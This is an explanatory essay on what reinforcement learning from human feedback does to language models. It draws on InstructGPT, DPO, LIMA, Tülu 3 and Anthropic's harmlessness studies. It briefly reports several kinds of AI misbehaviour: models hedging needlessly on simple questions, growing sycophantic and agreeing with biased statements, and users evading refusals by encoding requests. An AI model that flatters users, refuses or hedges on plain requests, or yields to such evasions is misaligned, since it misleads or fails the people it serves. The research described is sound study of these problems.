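# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly about politics or about following instructions?

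## How human feedback trains a model, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. For a language model, people compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. OpenAI applied it to a broad range of written requests in a model called InstructGPT, announced in January 2022. The company released ChatGPT at the end of that year, which made the technique famous.

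RLHF comes late in a chatbot's training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. The result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and a model that has been through it is called a tuned model. People disagree about what human feedback mainly does to a model in this later stage, and part of the disagreement depends on how the procedure works.

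### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request may not be an answer. Jan Leike, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, gave an example that Kahn reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). If a user types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, the model may continue with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change or the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike attributed this to GPT-3 continuing the pattern as if the request were text on a random webpage. Many web pages do consist of lists of questions. InstructGPT's reply to the same request began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

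Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give more cases in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a particular list did in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. They picked these prompts to make a point, and GPT-3 does answer the code question roughly half the time. Putting well-chosen examples before the request also helps a good deal. So the base model already has the ability but doesn't reliably use it when asked.

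A later base model shows the same thing in a milder form. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Meta's largest Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. A tuned model built on the same base gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

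Post-training uses far less computation and data than pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the figure at under 2% of pretraining's, and for that reason described the process as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

The 2022 InstructGPT recipe is still the standard description of RLHF, though laboratories have since changed much of it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Researchers call such people labelers, annotators or raters.

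Raters wrote example answers to 12,725 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The raters also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that could not follow them. The other 1,430 came from customers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface.

An example for a model to imitate shows one good answer, but not which other answers would be worse. Comparisons between answers provide that information, and they are often easier to collect than expert examples, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

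**Ranked answers and a reward model.** For each of 33,207 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons between pairs (4 × 3 / 2), and a ranking of nine contains 36. Over the whole set, this makes somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. For each pair, training reduces the following loss:

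loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the gap is 0, the reward model predicts that the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. The predicted chance that the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer is 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer, and training widens the gap. If the rater chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores harder to narrow the gap.

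This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the raters' own example answers averaged zero. They also tested how well reward models predict people's choices. The models matched the choices of the raters who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of raters whose data they had never received 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other in about 73% of cases, which left little room for improvement.

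The last step, reinforcement learning, used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, with no human answers or rankings attached. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer in place of a human rater, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

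The quantity that this step maximises is an average, over prompts and answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model at the start of the step, which for InstructGPT is the model that had learned from the example answers. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 2.3β, and the answer's score has to make up for it. The number β sets the price of moving away.

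*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring text and produce it every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers had already seen weaker forms of it in translation, summarising and dialogue, where output became repetitive and less fluent. The penalty also keeps the language model's output similar to the text the reward model learned from, which is the only kind of text the reward model scores reliably.

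InstructGPT's final version added a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because its scores on some academic tests had dropped. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin.

### The ideal solution

The score and the KL penalty together have an exact best solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates:

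π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each possible answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). The results are then divided by their total, Z, so that they sum to 1. In an invented example, the prompt asks for the moon landing explained to a six-year-old, only three answers are possible, and β is 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
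|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, written for adults | 60% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 21% |
| Accurate, written for a child | 30% | 2 | 7.39 | 2.217 | 78% |
| Off the subject | 10% | −1 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 1% |

The child's version would rise to 96% with β at 0.5, but only to 40% with β at 5. A real model has too many possible answers to sum over when computing Z, so training only approximates the solution.

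Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the revised belief. If two answers get the same reward, tuning doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In the ideal case, then, the tuned model keeps any tendency of the starting model, political or otherwise, that doesn't affect the reward.

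### Where the content comes from

In these formulas, r can stand for any preference, whether it concerns helpfulness, safety, politeness or politics. The same mathematics would train a model to answer in rhyme if raters consistently ranked rhymed answers first. What a model learns from feedback depends on which prompts the developers choose, who ranks the answers, and what the developers tell the raters to look for. Korbak and colleagues list these decisions, along with the raters' pay, and warn that each can introduce unintended bias.

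The InstructGPT paper reports a small example of this, in which the tuned model hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may have favoured answers that hedged, which would have taught the reward model to score such answers highly, and reinforcement learning would then have made the model hedge even on simple questions. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how an instruction to raters could become a trait of the model.

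The paper says the model takes after the raters, the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions, and the customers whose prompts made up most of the data. It does not claim a link to "human values" at large.

### DPO, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Developers have since found other ways to do parts of this job. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It begins with the ideal solution above and solves it for the reward:

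r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the language model can train directly on the comparisons. With β at 1, if training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score gap is log 4, or about 1.39, and the predicted probability of that preference is 80%. DPO has the same objective as RLHF and learns from the same kind of comparisons.

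With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of people, who mainly write the criteria it applies. Human preferences still influence the result through those criteria and through whatever the judging model learned in its own training.

Verifiable rewards don't use preferences. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether computer code passes its tests, and the model gets a reward only if the check succeeds. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and published a complete open recipe that runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. For the largest model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, from 30.4% to 49.8%, while the score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 63.4 to 59.9. Verifiable rewards then raised the mathematics score to 67.3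 and barely changed the chat result. This is one model and one recipe, but preference data and automatic checks clearly had different effects.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, treats RLHF, AI feedback, repeated rounds of DPO and verifiable rewards as separate methods, but people often call all of post-training "RLHF". That is understandable, since RLHF drew much of the field's interest in early 2023, just after ChatGPT; Lambert now describes it as "just one piece of post-training". *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a study of political orientation in Llama 3.1, points out that Meta post-trained that model without any reinforcement learning, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a procedure that samples many answers and keeps the best. A finding about Llama 3.1 is therefore not strictly a finding about RLHF, but it is still relevant to what preference training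 does, because DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF. Tam also notes that current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are trained with verifiable rewards, so human preference is now a smaller part of the process than it was for InstructGPT.

### Four readings of "mainly about"

Four views recur in the debate over human feedback. One is that it mainly teaches models to do what users ask. Another is that it mainly suppresses offensive, dangerous or otherwise harmful output. Critics who see it as political say that it imposes one side's judgements on contested questions. A more deflationary view is that it rewards whatever raters happen to approve of, whether or not anything deeper guides their approval.

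The deflationary view correctly describes the formulas, since the reward model learns only what raters chose. Its advocates and opponents disagree about what raters' approval reflects in practice. The other views conflict less than they seem to, because "mainly about" can mean at least four things.

The question can be about what developers intend, and the evidence for that is in their papers and their instructions to raters. Ouyang and colleagues say they want a model to act in accordance with the user's intention, which they take to include staying truthful and avoiding harm. But stated aims do not determine what a model learns, as the example of the cannonball and the pumpkin shows.

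Or it can refer to what most of the feedback concerns, which is measured by counting prompts and comparisons by subject. Such a count is the most objective evidence available, but it is a poor guide to the feedback's effects. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English and very little of it concerned computer code, yet the tuned model became better at following instructions in other languages and at answering questions about code. A small amount of feedback can evidently affect behavior well beyond its own subject, and the same might be true of feedback on refusals or political caution.

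The question can also be read as being about which behaviour changes most, which can be tested by giving the same prompts to a model before and after training. The largest change may be one that none of the four views describes. Lambert holds that preference training is largely about style, meaning the tone, format and warmth of an answer.

Finally, "mainly" can mean what matters most to society. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, so a slight bias in answers about elections or abortion could matter more than a large improvement in cover letters, even if only one prompt in a hundred were about politics. Researchers can't settle this with data, because the answer depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of consequence.

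Human feedback can be mainly about following instructions, in the sense that most of the data is, and still be political because of what is at stake. The two claims conflict if both are about changes in a model's behaviour, and then it also matters where a political lean comes from. Tam names three possible origins: raters' preferences, the pretraining text, and the tuning process itself. A lean already present in the base model might be worrying, but human feedback would not have caused it.

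## The view that human feedback teaches models to do what users ask

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT to follow users' intentions, by which they meant both explicit instructions and what a user would expect without having to ask, such as an answer that is true and not abusive. They also wanted the model to infer requests from patterns. If a prompt consists of several questions with answers, followed by a question without one, the user presumably wants the last question answered, even though the prompt contains no instruction.

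Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly told Axios when the company announced the model that AI systems should follow intentions "stated and unstated". However, he was referring to the intentions of "operators", who could be companies building products on the model as well as people typing into it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a better-known version of this view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that a base model contains a lot of knowledge but is hard to use, and that OpenAI uses RLHF to align it to "what humans want it to do". According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he added that the process works with "remarkably little data". He also suggested that RLHF may not even be mostly an alignment technique, because it also makes the system more usable by giving people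 what they want on the first try more often, even if the base model could already have produced it.

"What humans want" is ambiguous because users, raters and the general public may want different things. Altman's answer was that society would have to agree on very broad limits, within which countries and individual users could set their preferences. On this account, the model serves the user only within limits set by other people.

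The instructions to InstructGPT's raters fit this view fairly well. OpenAI asked them to try to infer what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. When a user's wishes conflicted with avoiding harm, OpenAI gave priority to helping the user during training and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. The resulting model followed most instructions even when that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation.

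But the raters were not the users. They saw only the text of a prompt, without knowing who had sent it or why, and Ouyang and colleagues accept that a rater's guess could differ from what the user meant. The model therefore learned from raters' estimates of what users intended.

### What the raters preferred

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Raters compared different models' answers to the same prompt. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of cases, with a margin of error of 3 points.

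That comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because nobody had trained it to answer plain requests. So the researchers also tested GPT-3 with a fixed opening text that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of them competed to find the best text, spending an hour each, and they kept the one that earned the highest reward-model score. This narrowed the gap, but InstructGPT still won 71% of the time, plus or minus 4 points.

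Training mattered more than size. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. Raters preferred the smaller model's answers, even when the larger one had the helpful opening text.

The researchers checked two ways the test could have favoured their own model. Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using early versions of InstructGPT and presumably wrote with such a model in mind. The results did not change significantly on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The raters had also supplied the training data, so the model might have learned their personal tastes. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

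Raters might prefer a model's answers overall simply because they like its manner, so their more specific judgements are better evidence that it did what the user asked. Raters also marked whether each answer had attempted the right task, kept to any explicit constraint in the request and made up facts. InstructGPT missed the task less often than GPT-3 and kept more often to constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs. Raters could measure invented facts in "closed" tasks, such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied. GPT-3 added information not in the text in 41% of cases, and InstructGPT in 21%.

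The model still had trouble when a request contained several constraints. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

When asked in French for a story about a frog, GPT-3 continued the prompt with more assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. However, InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. When asked a question about computer code, it gave an explanation that was not quite correct. The researchers did not measure how often it followed instructions in other languages or about code.

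In another of their examples, the user asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced a mock dialogue about tasting the essence of enlightenment. InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then described what "some experts" believe about socks helping the brain out of its meditative state. This reply met the user's explicit intention better than the implicit one. It took the question at face value, but a user who asked it sincerely would have been better served by hearing that the premise is false. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained few questions with false premises.

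Training on just any instructions was not enough to get these results. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, so a model trained on them can evidently improve at following instructions without getting much better at the open-ended writing and brainstorming that OpenAI's customers mostly wanted.

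### Whether examples alone would do

InstructGPT learned from examples of good answers before it learned from rankings, which raises a serious objection to this view. If imitating the examples already teaches a model to do what users ask, then the rankings and the reinforcement learning must serve some other purpose. The objection is weaker if "human feedback" includes the examples, since people wrote those too, but it still matters for RLHF in the strict sense.

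Reinforcement learning improved InstructGPT considerably, at least in the raters' judgment. They ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the helpful opening text, then the model trained on examples, and finally the model also trained with reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons, they preferred the final model to the one trained only on examples 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 points.

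However, the comparison was unequal. The rankings covered more than twice as many prompts as the examples did. Training the largest model on examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), while training the final model took 60. Nobody reported what would have happened if OpenAI had spent the extra money on more and better examples.

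**LIMA.** Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Meta and several universities, tried something close to that the following year in *LIMA*. They trained a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta's first LLaMA family on 1,000 examples, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote another 200 themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

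The researchers then gave LIMA and five other models 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with each other model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, a model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These shares include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers closely and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training examples, 16 answers met the requirements.

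From this they proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They argue that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with users. If so, a rather small number of examples should be enough for that later training. A smaller finding fits this well: adding only 30 hand-made dialogues to the training set dramatically improved the model's ability to hold a conversation.

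LIMA is good evidence that a model can learn to answer requests without RLHF. It is weaker evidence about how RLHF and examples compare, because it was tested against models with different base models. Its result against DaVinci003, for example, could partly reflect a difference in pretraining. The comparison with Alpaca avoids this problem, since Zhou and colleagues rebuilt Alpaca on LIMA's base model with 52,000 automatically generated examples, and people preferred LIMA's answers. But that comparison is between training on a few good examples and training on many mediocre ones, and it doesn't involve RLHF.

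Human preference also entered LIMA through the selection of its training data, although no reward model learned from those preferences. For the examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where readers' votes set each post's score, the researchers took high-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if its score was at least 10. They used votes to find the Reddit material as well. In a separate test on a smaller model, training on filtered rather than unfiltered Stack Exchange data produced answers that ChatGPT rated half a point higher on a six-point scale. The researchers also chose by hand which saved version of the model to keep, because the usual automatic measure didn't track the quality of its answers.

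ChatGPT's success, often cited as proof of what RLHF can do, had several possible causes. Besides RLHF, ChatGPT had a stronger base model than the original GPT-3, training on dialogue, and a free web page that anyone could open. Altman told Fridman that the underlying model was not what mattered, and credited ChatGPT's usability, meaning both the RLHF and the interface. But we cannot tell from its popularity how much each of these contributed, and supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would plausibly have produced a chatbot that impressed people nearly as much.

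One reply is that the methods should be compared on their worst answers rather than their average ones. A company that opens a chatbot to the public worries about the rare terrible answer, especially when users are trying to provoke one. Examples of good answers do little to prevent this. Rankings of the model's own output are better suited to it, because raters see the mistakes the model makes and can mark them down. The two methods might then perform similarly on ordinary requests and differ a lot on hostile or unusual ones. LIMA's results are compatible with this, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge limits to its robustness. But if this reply is right, it also weakens the view that feedback teaches models to do what users ask, because preventing embarrassing answers is a different service.

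### What each stage contributes

To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers need to train the same base model in different ways and compare the results. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using two base models and two kinds of task, summarising and following instructions. They measured how well each version handled inputs unlike its training data and how varied its output was.

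Models trained with RLHF handled new inputs better than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and the advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training inputs. This supports the view that RLHF helps models do what users ask, since users often send requests that developers didn't anticipate. It also suggests that a test on ordinary prompts could understate the benefit.

The likely reason is that a reward model can score answers to prompts for which nobody wrote an example, so the language model trains on far more situations. The comparison of the stages does not by itself prove this explanation.

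Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit on how far a model's performance on new data can fall short of its performance in training. Under their assumptions, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples, so four times as much data would halve it. The proof requires the reward to be a linear function of a set of features, and the training data to cover those features well enough. It also covers only performance as measured by the reward, so if raters misjudged what users wanted, the model would carry their misjudgement over to new prompts just as reliably.

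In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF made output significantly less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, on a range of measures. This is not a problem when someone asks for the boiling point of water, but someone who asks for twenty possible café names has reason to mind if the model keeps returning to the same few. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, reports the same narrowing and says that RLHF can also damage calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives an answer matches how often such answers are right. In these respects, training on preferences can make a model less useful to its users.

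That review also noted that nobody had yet comprehensively compared how RLHF and supervised fine-tuning change as models grow. This gap matters because model size could explain much of the disagreement. A benefit that is large in a small model may disappear in a bigger one that already handles most requests after supervised fine-tuning.

Altman's description of the human data needed as "remarkably little" has held up quite well. According to *ALMA* (2024), the usual approach by late 2024 relied on millions of annotated samples. Its method began with a Llama 3 base model, about 5,000 example answers and about 4,000 human judgements. The model then generated most of its own training data over repeated rounds, with a judging model choosing among the answers. The result came close to Meta's tuned version of Llama 3. This supports half of LIMA's claim, because a few thousand pieces of human input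 were enough. But the method still trained on preferences, nearly all of which came from a model.

### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check whether a model has followed some instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs, without a human judge. Lambert and colleagues call this skill precise instruction following, and they trained their Tülu 3 models for it at every stage. They began with 25 types of constraint from IFEval, a public test of this skill, and wrote one or two sample instructions for each. For supervised fine-tuning, they then had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce almost 30,000 new instructions with answers, each from the viewpoint of a different invented persona, such as a machine learning researcher, to keep them varied. Other prompts, made by attaching constraints to ordinary requests, were used in the preference data and in the final stage, which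 trained with verifiable rewards.

The scores after each stage show where the improvement came from. IFEval measures the share of prompts on which a model satisfies the constraints. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model picks the tested model's answer over a reference answer, and corrects for length.

| Model and test | After examples | After preferences (DPO) | After verifiable rewards |
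|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70 billion parameters, IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 70 billion parameters, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |

On the smaller model, preference training raised the IFEval score by 8.3 points, so it can teach a model to follow instructions. On the larger one it added only half a point, because supervised fine-tuning had already brought the score to 82.1. (On the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, it added 2.6 points.) Verifiable rewards added about a point in each case. On AlpacaEval 2, preference training raised both scores by more than 20 points.

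These results count against the idea that preference training is what makes a modern model obey literal instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, training on examples had already achieved most of what the whole procedure would. The results don't show that verifiable rewards now play that role either, since that stage added so little. Preference training had its largest effect on how often a judge preferred the model's answer, and a judge may respond to tone and layout as well as to whether the answer does what was asked.

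A language model made most of the comparisons in the preference data, so the experiment is largely a test of AI feedback and provides limited evidence about human feedback. The developers also deliberately added constraint-following prompts, which made up about a fifth of the prompts available for that data. Without them, the smaller model's 8.3-point gain might have been lower. Because the training used the same 25 types of constraint as the test, the IFEval scores may also overstate how well the models handle other types.

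Developers have since made heavier use of verifiable rewards to train reasoning models, but they still use preference training. In January 2026, Li and colleagues still described RLHF and its variants as the dominant ways of aligning language models with human intent. But "variants" can include methods in which people judge very few answers themselves.

For most requests, a program can't fully check whether a model did what the user asked. It can confirm that a letter of condolence has three paragraphs, but not that the letter would comfort anyone, and three paragraphs on an unrelated subject would pass the same check. The instructions in IFEval are an exception, because programs can largely handle them and leave human preferences to shape style, tone and values. OpenAI gave this limit of automatic checks as its reason for using human preferences in 2022, saying that its goals were complex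 and subjective and that simple automatic measures did not fully capture them.

That leaves preferences to cover mostly what Ouyang and colleagues called implicit intention, which includes style and tone. Someone who asks for a letter of condolence wants a gentle one even if they don't say so, and a model that writes a cold one has not done what they asked. Implicit intention also includes some judgements about values, such as whether the letter should mention that the death was a suicide. A rater who compares two such letters makes one choice based on both what the user would want and what is appropriate to say.

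## The view that human feedback is there to prevent toxic and harmful output

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, people were already describing its RLHF as mainly an effort to stop it from saying offensive things. A company with a public chatbot had good reason to do this, because journalists and other users would try to provoke racist remarks and publish them. On this account, raters ask the model awkward questions, mark down offensive answers and reward polite refusals. The training also changes answers to questions they didn't ask, so a model trained not to make racist remarks also makes fewer sexist ones.

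Users found ways around ChatGPT's refusals almost immediately, for instance by encoding a request or writing it in an odd style. OpenAI may still have trained ChatGPT to prevent harmful output, since training can fail to achieve its purpose. OpenAI had not released the details of that training, so better evidence comes from models whose developers described theirs.

### How harmlessness enters the training

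Developers call this goal harmlessness and distinguish it from helpfulness to the user. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained for both. Raters held conversations with a model that offered two answers at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as abusive language or a plan for robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful answer so that training could favour the less harmful one. Anthropic mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

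The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness, which reduced harmlessness to about 27% of the total. That is a large share, but even in a project with harmlessness in its title, most of the feedback was about helpfulness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A detailed plan for a bank robbery is the more helpful answer to someone who asks for one, but also the more harmful. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on comparisons for one goal, the models predicted raters' choices for the other with accuracy far below the 50% expected by chance, so what they had learned was systematically wrong for that other goal.

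Anthropic solved this by training one reward model on both sets together. It learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models were better at both and less sensitive to the exact proportions of the two sets. People could provoke harmful output far more easily from language models trained only for helpfulness than from those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were still very helpful.

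In the harmlessness conversations, raters chose the worse answer, which then became part of the conversation, so the conversations kept getting worse. They contained plenty of bad behaviour and few examples of a model handling a bad situation well. The researchers thought this had made it harder to train for both goals, and advised others to have raters choose the better answer instead.

Anthropic's helpful-only models were also trained with RLHF, so the technique makes a model harmless only if the comparisons favor harmless responses. The main method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, used human feedback only to train for helpfulness and took the feedback on harmlessness from an AI model.

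*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta instead trained two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and public data. The safety model trained on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with about 10% helpfulness data mixed in, so the judgements of Anthropic's raters about harm also influenced Meta's chatbot.

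Under either arrangement, the developers, rather than the raters, weigh the would-be robber's satisfaction against the bank's interests. They do this by choosing the mix of data or by deciding how to combine two scores into the single reward that reinforcement learning needs.

### InstructGPT put helpfulness first

OpenAI's raters had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and their instructions for training put helpfulness first. The raters could still take abusive or biased language into account, so Bai and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they describe InstructGPT as having had no harmlessness training.

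Ouyang and colleagues gave reasons for this order. Whether an output does harm depends on its use. Toxic text is harmful in a customer-service chat but useful to someone building a toxicity detector. Different products would need different refusals, and a model trained to refuse might also start turning down innocent requests. Early in the project, raters marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the label because raters had to speculate too much about how customers would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an answer contained violence or denigrated a protected class. Most of these turned up too rarely in customers' requests to show a significant difference between models.

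The researchers measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, some of which invite an offensive continuation. An automatic detector scored the continuations, and raters judged the continuations of 1,729 of the openings.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

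These results are what one would expect from a model that had mainly learned to follow instructions. If the training had mainly suppressed offensive language, the improvement should have remained when the prompt did not ask for respect, and asking for toxic text should have had less effect. Raters also did not reward low toxicity by itself. The version trained only on example answers was the least toxic, but raters liked its continuations least and found them the least natural. Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be giving very short or degenerate responses, and a model that writes almost nothing can easily avoid offence.

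The researchers found no improvement in bias either. They used two sets of paired sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of the person described, and checked how evenly the model divided its probability between the sentences in each pair. An even split scores the maximum of 1 bit, and a 90% to 10% split scores 0.47. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, and its scores fell when it was asked to be respectful. But this measure counts any strong preference as bias, even one for the sentence that goes against the stereotype. The researchers suspected that the request had simply made the model more certain of whatever it wrote.

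InstructGPT is good evidence that RLHF can make a model much more useful without making it much less toxic. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because OpenAI had already announced that it would explore training models to refuse requests.

### What happens when the data includes harmlessness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested what Anthropic's mixed data does to a model. They first trained four open base models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred answers in about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They then trained each model further on the comparisons themselves, once with PPO and once with DPO. They measured five qualities before and after, and averaged the changes over the models and both methods.

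| Quality | Test | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a sentence opening | Negligible |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% |
| Ethics | Recognising 983 wrong actions as wrong | Improved by 31% |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% |
| Privacy | Revealing details that the prompt had called private | Up 12% |

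The percentages are relative changes. In the ethics test, for instance, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of the wrong actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

The toxicity result has a plausible explanation in the data. The automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers would therefore have taught the models some toxic language, and training on the comparisons would then have reduced it by roughly the same amount.

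The researchers suggest that the rise in stereotypes came from sycophancy, because training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with the user. They did not test this separately, but the design of the tests makes it a serious possibility, and it may also explain the improvement in ethics. In the stereotype test, the biased answer was always "yes, I agree". In the ethics test, every action was wrong, so the correct answer to "is this morally wrong?" was always "yes". A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore score as more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second.

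The findings also changed between versions of the paper. In the first, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained five models from a single family, and PPO made the larger ones more toxic. On openings that invited toxic text, it raised the largest model's toxicity score from 0.51 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO raised that model's error rate on the ethics test from 38% to 54%, whereas in the published version DPO lowered the average error rate. The rise in agreement with stereotypes is the more reliable finding because it appeared in both versions.

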